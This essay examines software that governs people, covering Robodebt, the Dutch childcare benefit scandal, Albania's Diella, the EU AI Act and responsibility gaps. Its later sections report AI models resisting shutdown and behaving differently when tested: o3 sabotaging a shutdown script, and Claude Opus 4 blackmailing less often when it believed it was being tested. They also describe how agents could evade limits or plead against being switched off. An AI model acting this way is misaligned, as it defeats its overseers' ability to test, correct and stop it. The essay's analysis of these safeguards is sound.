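
A program can gain power over people without breaking into anything, because a government can openly give it decisions to make. Software already helps to work out who owes tax, who receives a benefit and which families an inspector should visit. When such a program goes wrong, people learn of the harm from a letter rather than from a visible failure such as a power cut.

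Most software that affects people does not govern them. It makes sense to say that a system governs someone when its output determines what happens to them unless somebody steps in, they cannot practically avoid it, and they cannot reach anyone who can correct it.

A navigation app only suggests a route, which the driver can ignore. A bank's automatic loan check can turn a customer down, but the customer can go to another bank, unless every bank buys its scores from the same company. An automatic passport gate can stop a traveller who has no other way home, but an officer at a nearby desk can let her through.

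All of these conditions come in degrees. Even if the law provides for an appeal, one that takes two years and requires a lawyer is out of reach for someone who needs the money for this month's rent. The more easily people can get a system's decisions corrected, the less it governs them.

A system could meet all three conditions without any understanding of the people it affects. Before most of this software existed, people were already asking whether that lack of understanding makes things worse and whose understanding is missing.

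### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, about Norbert Wiener's new book *Cybernetics*. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) counts the article among the first in the general press on the new computing machines. Hardly any real computers existed at the time, and France had none.

Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect figures on production and markets, combine them with what is known about average human psychology, work out how a situation would probably develop, and look for the most favourable decision. He compared government to a game in the mathematical sense, with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level. Without using force, the state could leave its opponents a choice between quick ruin and co-operation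 with the plan.

Dubarle doubted that this would happen soon. The machine would need enormous amounts of information, and its predictions might not stay accurate, because people change how they behave when they see the results. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election victory. Dubarle thought people could be made predictable enough if most of them were either unaware of what was going on or willing to leave decisions to a few privileged players. He feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice.

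Earlier in the article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in French, Dubarle mentioned a more modest possibility, that a machine might carry out all the operations of a postal cheque office. It would only have to apply a procedure to each account, not predict how society would develop. The systems that have since come closest to governing people resemble this office much more than his state machine.

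Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle at length but disagreed with him about the danger. In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener warned that one person or group might use governing machines, "though helpless by themselves", to control everyone else. He did not fear that the machines would gain independent control of humanity, because he thought they were far too crude. He also warned that political leaders might, without the machines, use techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if someone had designed them mechanically.

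Wiener left open the possibility of danger from the machines themselves, though people sometimes quote this passage as if he had ruled it out. He wrote that people had been saved "so far" because a machine could not "yet" take account of the wide range of possibilities in human life. A few pages later, he warned that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to decide as its owners would have. This had become his main concern by the time of his 1960 article in *Science*.

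Wiener also thought that an organisation could be a machine. When people work in an office as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, he wrote, it hardly matters that they are made of flesh and blood. A machine could also be designed like an organisation. Triclot describes how Louis Couffignal, who designed early French calculating machines, meant his machine to replace an office of human calculators and treated its design mainly as a problem of organising work.

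### Three arguments about missing understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that organisations come to depend on programs nobody understands. Many people write a large program over many years, and most of them eventually leave. After enough corrections and additions, nobody can explain the whole program, and by then the organisation cannot work without it. Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can know the criteria behind its decisions, and that the criteria are very hard to change because any large alteration might break the program.

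His argument assumes that people must understand how a program works to know its criteria. That assumption is too strong in some cases. An auditor can learn a good deal about the criteria by submitting made-up applications and comparing the results, although she can test only the cases she thinks of.

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody." Bureaucracy divides each decision among so many offices that no single person has made it, so there is no one people can ask to answer for it. Tyranny, in the traditional sense, is government that does not have to account for itself, and Arendt therefore thought rule by Nobody was the most tyrannical kind of government.

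A critic could reply that somebody usually did make the decision and is just hard to find. The harder that person is to find, the weaker this defense of the bureaucracy becomes. A claimant who needs a court or a public inquiry to identify the person responsible is, for practical purposes, in the position Arendt described.

The philosopher John Danaher made a newer argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government that relies on algorithms to structure and limit what people can do. The argument has two premises:

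1. Public decisions that bind people are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedures behind them and understand those procedures.
2. Relying on algorithms increasingly prevents people from doing either.

Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even good ones. Danaher considered both resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, and was not optimistic about either. The argument is weakest on how much understanding legitimacy requires. Very few taxpayers could explain the tax code, but most people do not think this makes every tax bill illegitimate. Perhaps it is enough if someone on the taxpayer's side, such as an accountant or a judge, can follow the reasoning.

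The arguments lead to different remedies. A short program that anyone can read would satisfy Weizenbaum, but not Arendt if no official had to answer for the result. A highly accurate program would still trouble Danaher if the people it affected could not follow or influence it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these arguments because its central calculation was simple division. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), which summarises the public inquiry, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

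Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, often a whole year. A program compared the two sets of figures. Where they differed, the department asked the claimant to explain, sometimes about a job that had ended years before. If the claimant did not reply, or could not find the old payslips, the program typically spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

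Before the scheme, staff looked into such differences themselves and could ask employers for records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 a week.

A hypothetical example shows what averaging does. Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. In this simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Mia earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full A$600 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$7,800 in total. She is paid that amount, so she owes nothing.

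The tax office's record shows that Mia earned A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and counts A$1,000 of income for each fortnight, including those when she had no job.

| Per fortnight | Working half | Benefit half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit Mia received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | None claimed | A$150 |

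On earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, Mia's benefit falls by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$450. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a debt of A$5,850, three-quarters of what she received. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so there is no underpayment to offset the debt.

Averaging would have been accurate for someone with the same earnings all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that many claimants do not work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result, because the academic year and the tax year do not line up.

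### How the scheme lasted four years

The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee. That is an average of about A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

The scheme met all three conditions for governing someone. Its output determined the debt unless the claimant produced evidence against it. People who depended on benefits could not avoid it, and neither could many who had stopped claiming years earlier. Errors were hard to correct, partly because the first letters did not give the phone number of the team that handled the cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could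 not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Markers on their files should have excluded some of them from the scheme or got them more help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed.

Some claimants did appeal, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaging. But a tribunal member could cancel only the debt under appeal. The department did not appeal these defeats to the tribunal's higher level, and the lower level did not publish its decisions, so the next claimant had to start again. For contestability, someone therefore has to be able to change a rule that many people have successfully challenged, as well as correct individual decisions.

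In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that this use of averaging would be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention their advice. By the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful that month. In 2020, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

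The Royal Commission, an independent inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Two mothers had told it that their sons killed themselves after the department pursued the men for debts. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted her in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

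The scheme also failed financially. It was part of a package of measures that the government expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$971 million in costs to government agencies, a A$1.2 billion settlement and A$112 million in compensation. The settlement figure seems to include the compensation, as well as refunds and cancelled debts, so adding all three amounts would probably count the compensation twice. The agencies' costs alone would have used up most of the planned savings.

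### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority did use a learned model, so its treatment of parents claiming childcare benefit comes closer to Weizenbaum's worry. From 2013 to 2019, a model trained on earlier applications gave each new one a risk score, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

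Parents often could not know about this selection, and could not easily challenge it. The data protection regulator later found that the authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

The largest harms came after the selection. The authority interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, if they had left a small part of the childcare costs unpaid or could not prove they had paid it. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also treated some parents as fraudsters on very little evidence and refused them ordinary repayment plans. Dutch authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

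It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. In one of the best-known groups of cases, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the childcare agency the families used, which did not require a risk score. The model selected who would be inspected, but people decided the consequences, under a rule that any lawyer could have explained.

In Australia, by contrast, the calculation produced the debt, often before any official had examined the case. Using real payslips instead of averaged income would have removed most of the problem there. Replacing the Dutch model with a random draw would have spread the checks more fairly, but the parents selected would still have faced the same demands.

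### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given its software a higher title than either country has. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" named Diella. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported his promise that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The government did not say who would supervise it. The national information agency had introduced Diella that January as an assistant on the state's online services website, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

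A year later, Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the procurement agency described the Diella project as still in development, and that no named person was legally responsible for it. In ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), an expert called Diella an ordinary electronic service with a face and a name.

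Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, mainly because the decrees did not set general rules that it could review in this way and because the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges dissented.

The court published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it described Diella as a platform for processing data in public tenders, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. The decrees gave the prime minister the task of setting up and running Diella, but did not make it a member of the cabinet. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) adds that responsibility for anything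 officials do through AI stays with the body or official who holds the legal power.

No public evidence shows that Diella has awarded a tender on its own. Its documented work is helping people find services and obtain documents. In November, 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported on a video message in Diella's voice. The message claimed more than 3 million interactions and help with over 160,000 documents since January 2025, and presented procurement as a new task. These are the government's figures, and they measure use of the website, not decisions about contracts.

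Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it manually. That is a sensible change from his original promise, but a company that finds a mistake also needs someone with the authority to cancel the award before the winner starts building.

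Diella has a minister's title but very little power for now, because its output decides very little. Robodebt governed hundreds of thousands of people, even though it had no title or face.

### The officials' part

One could object that officials did the governing in all of these cases. Ministers and civil servants chose averaging, kept it after warnings, and hired the debt collectors. Dutch officials and judges applied the repayment rule. On this view, calling it government by software repeats an excuse the officials would like to use.

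Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, made a similar point in a 1980 *Le Monde* article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. He wrote that a computer answers questions, but people always think of the questions and ask them. He thought people surrender their freedom when they hide behind the machine's lack of responsibility.

The objection is right about who was to blame, and it fits Wiener's claim that the danger lies in the people who use such machines. But the program changed what those officials could do. If staff had had to examine each case, the department could not have started 20,000 a week, and some staff would probably have noticed that people like Mia had no job during the fortnights in question.

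Supporters of Weizenbaum and Danaher have a stronger reply, which is that people can answer for a decision only if they can give the reasons for it. An official who accepts a program's output without understanding how the program reached it cannot give those reasons. If nobody else can either, nobody can answer for the decision, even if many people approved it.

This reply does not fit Robodebt very well. A department official could have explained averaging to a claimant in two minutes. The reasons were available but bad, so understanding the program better would not have helped unless someone had also been willing to act on it. Arendt's account fits better, since the lawyers, policy staff, ministers and debt collectors each dealt with one part of the scheme. Her "Nobody" was in fact a number of people, but no ordinary claimant could have found them, and it took a Royal Commission with 115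 witnesses to establish who had known what.

The reply fits the Dutch risk scores much better, because the official holding the file could not tell the parent why the model had selected her. It would also fit a language model, which, when asked to justify a refusal, can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its output. The claimant might then use her appeal to argue against reasons that played no part in the decision.

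The officials who choose to use an opaque system can still answer for that choice, and Albania's court was right to leave responsibility with them. But the claimant wants to know why she in particular has to pay, and the officials don't explain that by saying they decided to rely on the model.

It is less clear that the *program* needs to understand anything. Suppose a far more capable system had sent Mia's letter and correctly inferred from her file that she was out of work. If its instructions still required it to average her income, and it followed them, she would have received the same bill. A program like that could have warned the department, but lawyers and tribunal members already had. Mia needed someone, or something, that both understood her case and had the authority to change the result.

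### When rules are fairer than officials

Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama telling the New York Times that technology has no friends, does not accept a coffee and does not fear reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where completely fair dealings are difficult. His argument for Diella should be taken seriously, because someone who has lost a contract to an official's brother-in-law may reasonably prefer a program that does not understand family ties.

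Human decisions can also vary for no good reason. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared US asylum decisions and found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants could hardly explain such a large gap. A fixed rule would at least treat identical cases the same way.

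Learned models may also sometimes improve on human judgement. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail decisions in New York City. From a simulation on past cases, they estimated that following its predictions could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without any increase in crime. In the main results, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. Still, refusing to use any such tool does not necessarily protect defendants.

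These are good reasons to automate some decisions, but they do not show that a program will be impartial. Someone has to write the criteria for a tender, and a bribe can go to that person instead. Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella over alleged bid-rigging. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that the agency's director and deputy director face charges, that prosecutors have not yet indicted any of the accused, and that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. There is no evidence that anyone has corrupted the system, but the case shows that removing officials from the final decision leaves others in a position to influence it.

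Consistency can also do harm. A wrong rule in a national program affects everyone the program covers, many more people than appear before one harsh immigration judge. Robodebt applied the same mistaken assumption to casual workers and students across Australia.

But consistency also made the mistake easier to undo, because the department had used one method and could identify and cancel every debt that relied on averaging. No one could do the same for decades of unrecorded favours in a procurement office. The case for automated rules is strongest where officials publish the rule, record every use of it, and let someone outside the department suspend it for everyone once people start winning their appeals. In Australia, tribunal members recognised the error years before the scheme ended, but they could correct it only for the claimant in front of them.

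## Where the question of authentic AI changes practice

Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people using simple division, which hardly anyone would call authentic AI. Its letters would have done the same harm if a learned model had produced them. Yet European law treats the two programs very differently, contrary to what someone would expect if they thought a system's nature had no bearing on practical risk.

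### What counts as AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, and that definition does not require consciousness. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some independence from people, and may keep adapting once in use. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for "explicit or implicit objectives". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence physical or virtual surroundings.

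The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply this definition, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. In most cases, whether software qualifies depends on the word "infers". Software qualifies if its builders used machine learning or a method that reasons from knowledge experts have encoded, but not if it only carries out rules that people wrote. The system's objectives can be ones that an observer deduces from its behaviour, much as Dennett's chess player deduces that the computer wants to win.

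Some of the resulting classifications are odd. An email spam filter trained on labelled messages counts as an AI system. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula, although the program has agency within chess and the spam filter has none. It also excludes learned software that allocates bandwidth on a satellite network, if the software performs about as well as established methods. The Commission regards this as "basic data processing" and treats a technique's long use as a sign that it belongs in that category. But it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, so the chess program's exclusion is less certain than it looks.

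### Critical infrastructure and the postponed dates

The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. Its main safety requirements apply to uses it lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

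The Act's preamble describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives software that monitors water pressure as an example. On that reading, a learned model that monitors the pressure is high-risk, but one that runs the pumps might not be. The Act's definition is wider and includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A court would have good reason to prefer the wider definition, since the model running the pumps can do more damage.

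The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and machinery.

Suppose three systems each did serious harm in the EU after those dates. The first is a router like the one that helped ground flights across the United States. It follows settings and protocols that people wrote, so it is not an AI system, even if its network is critical digital infrastructure. The second is a program that averages people's incomes by a fixed rule, so it is not an AI system either.

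The third is a language-model agent. The Commission gives language models as an example of AI. Whether the agent is high-risk depends on its use, and reclaiming benefits for a public authority would make it high-risk because the Act lists that use. So either program could give a claimant like Mia the same false debt, but only the agent's provider would have had to meet the Act's requirements.

Some of this difference makes sense, because a learned model is harder to inspect than a fixed rule. Other laws also apply to ordinary software. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, whatever method it uses. The EU's revised product liability rules treat all software as a product. But the AI Act would still not require a department that relied on averaging to test its calculation on people with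 uneven earnings, which would have exposed the error in Robodebt within minutes.

How people build a system affects how they should check it. This is a reason to ask whether anyone can inspect the software and predict what it will do, which is a narrower question than whether it is authentic AI. The Act addresses that narrower question only roughly.

### The alleged responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from its surroundings cannot fully do either, so it would be unfair to blame them for what it does. Blaming the machine would make no sense. Matthias thought society must either give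 up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face harm for which nobody is responsible.

If he is right, it matters in practice whether a system learns, because an owner can predict what a relay will do but not what a learning system will do. The usual reply is that responsibility requires less foresight than he assumes. Someone who keeps a tiger in a weak cage can foresee that it might attack a visitor, even without knowing which one. Similarly, a manager who puts unpredictable software in charge of a city's pumps, with no limit on its commands, is responsible for that choice. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases.

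Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), replied that Matthias had treated several problems as one. It may be hard to find someone who deserves blame, someone who can explain what happened, an official who has to answer to the public, or an engineer who feels obliged to prevent the next failure. These gaps can occur separately, and some can occur without a machine that learns. Under Robodebt, for example, claimants had nobody to answer for their debts, although any official could have predicted what the calculation would do.

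The law can also make somebody pay without finding anyone to blame, as it often does with dangerous animals and defective products. That compensates victims, but it may not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. Danaher calls this unmet wish a *retribution gap*.

Matthias's argument is strongest in a case where everyone was careful. The developers tested the model, the operators limited its commands and watched it closely, and it still did something nobody could reasonably have expected. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same is true when a bridge collapses because of a flaw unknown to engineers at the time, and most people would call that an accident. Learning machines may produce more such accidents, which is a reason to decide in advance who will pay for them.

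### Laws against machine personhood

Some American legislators worry that companies will try to blame their machines. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine states have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. The bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises Tennessee's law as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

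Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it did not advance in the Senate. Missouri's Senate passed a wider AI bill on 6 May, but a House committee voted against it six days later, according to FastDemocracy. An earlier version, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, contained an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported in September that the Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability.

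The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Owners or users would be responsible for any harm an AI system causes, and developers would be liable for defects in certain cases. Owners could not avoid liability by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". The bill's definition of AI includes some software that uses "rules-based logic", so it covers programs that the European definition leaves out.

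The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the committee that has to approve it. He said in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that none of the AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote. Lawmakers have until mid-December to pass them.

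Without its clause on sentience, Ohio's bill would still make the AI's owner pay. Existing law doesn't tie liability to sentience either, since people can sue a company but not a dog. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Cody Maynard, said in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. According to The Regulatory Review, he also wanted to keep companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Lawmakers could prevent that with a rule about who pays, without deciding whether AI is sentient.

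The Regulatory Review objects that these laws declare certainty on a question scientists have not settled. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a scientific body trigger a review. The essay goes too far in claiming that the laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them. Still, an expiry date would have few drawbacks and would not weaken the liability rules.

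Granting AI systems legal personhood could affect safety more directly than any statement about sentience. A system that could own money, sign contracts and go to court would have more control authority, whether or not it felt anything. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to today's most advanced systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. Legislators can withhold those powers on safety grounds alone, and they have good reason to do so while nobody can reliably check an AI system's aims.

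### Hesitating at the off switch

People act on what they believe about a machine, even when they are wrong. In *Illusions of AI Consciousness* (*Science*, 2025), Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino argued that believing AI to be conscious carries risks of its own. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* summarises two of them. The belief could hinder efforts to make capable systems safe, and it could require institutional changes for which society has no framework yet.

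The first risk is easiest to see when an operator has to shut a system down. If she thinks the system is conscious, she may feel that stopping it resembles killing it. She may wait for more evidence or ask a colleague while the harm continues. At the rate Knight Capital was losing money, each minute of hesitation would have cost about $10 million. If many people shared her belief, they might support laws that gave the system a right to keep running, and she would no longer be allowed to stop it.

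Aike Horstmann and colleagues found this kind of hesitation in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interacting Humans from Switching the Robot Off?* (2018). At the end of a session with a small humanoid robot, the researchers told participants that they could switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, and the rest took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. Nobody was in danger, and an operator watching a city lose its water would probably act faster. The experiment also did not show that participants thought the robot was conscious. But the plea was a recording of a few sentences, and a language model can produce a much more persuasive one without feeling anything.

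A system with agency might learn to make such pleas because they work. Its developers could not then treat a plea as good evidence of an inner life, and the operator would have to decide without knowing whether the plea was sincere.

The opposing concern is that an AI might be sentient and able to suffer, and that people who had trained themselves to ignore every sign of suffering would never find out. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have interests of their own in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for this. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model, so a mistake about one design could wrong many beings.

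The two concerns conflict less than they seem to when a system must be shut down, because switching a program off does not usually destroy it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and a utility could likewise save a controller's state before restarting it. Even if the system is conscious, this is more like putting a patient under anaesthetic than killing him. People also accept restraining someone who is endangering others, without denying that the person is conscious. Operators can therefore have a firm rule to stop the system first, while someone else considers afterwards what the company owes it.

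The conflict is harder to avoid in training. If a system has interests, developers might wrong it by retraining it to want something else or by threatening it in tests, yet they may need to do both to make it safe. Its nature would then affect what they should do. "Practical risk", which so far has covered only risk to people, would also include risk to the system.

Bengio and Elmoznino recommend building AI that is more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least for now. That would reduce both risks, if enough companies were willing to do it.

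### Does talk of rebellion distract from present harm?

Some critics think talking about rebellious machines does damage because it takes attention from the harm software already does. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry about stories of superintelligence. One said that vivid thought experiments make such risks very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they are the greatest risks.

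*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

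People in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The frightening headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 of a point.

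In the May experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The larger June experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The May result was probably chance too, although a small effect remains possible.

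These experiments are good evidence that scary headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about governments. Someone filling in a survey can rate every risk highly, but a regulator who assigns all ten of its inspectors to rogue AI has nobody left to check a benefits program. To test whether such headlines divert governments from other harms, researchers would have to track budgets, hearings and staff time over several years. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were also about existential risk in general, and a story about a machine that becomes conscious and hates us might have a different effect.

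Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest another problem, which is that such stories may not move people much. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their preprint comes from advocacy groups with an interest in finding effective messages, but this part fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about people's priorities.

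The conflict over attention would matter less if the same precautions worked against both a faulty relay and a machine with its own aims. A water company could then prepare for both without deciding which it had.

### Ordinary safeguards with and without agency

Many of the same precautions do help in both cases, but a few depend heavily on whether the system can respond to them.

Testing is the clearest example. A relay behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive far less often when it had stated that it was being tested. A program without agency can also cheat on a test if a person designs it to. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Investigators could look for the people who wrote the rule for doing this, but there may be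 no such rule to find in a learned agent.

A system with agency needs a more independent shut-off, one that the system itself cannot reach. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of simple tasks and warned it that a script would shut down the computer before it finished them. In 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, the model interfered with the script. It could do so because the script was a file it could access, whereas a hand-operated switch would have been out of its reach.

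Limits on commands, fallbacks and appeals depend less on whether the AI is an agent. Locking a valve protects it from both a jammed sensor and a scheming agent, though the agent might find another way to empty the pipes. Crews who can run the pumps by hand can do so whatever went wrong with the software. An appeal works if the person hearing it can see the original records and change the result, but if the system wrote those records, it might have distorted them.

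The table assumes that both systems have the same control authority.

| Safeguard | System without agency | System with agency | Equally effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Finds faults in the conditions that testers try | May miss behaviour that appears only when the system does not expect a test | No |
| Limits on commands | Prevent the harm if they cover every dangerous command | Also have to cover combinations of harmless commands and other routes to the same result | Only if the limits are outside the system's reach and cover those routes |
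| Independent shut-off | Works once someone notices the problem | Works only if the system cannot disable the switch, move elsewhere or talk the operator out of using it | No, unless the switch is physically separate and staff use it promptly |
| Fallback | Works if it shares no faulty part and staff have practised | Works under the same conditions, if the system cannot interfere with it | Nearly |
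| Appeal | Works if a person can correct both the decision and the rule behind it | Works in the same way, if the reviewer has records that the system could not alter | Nearly |
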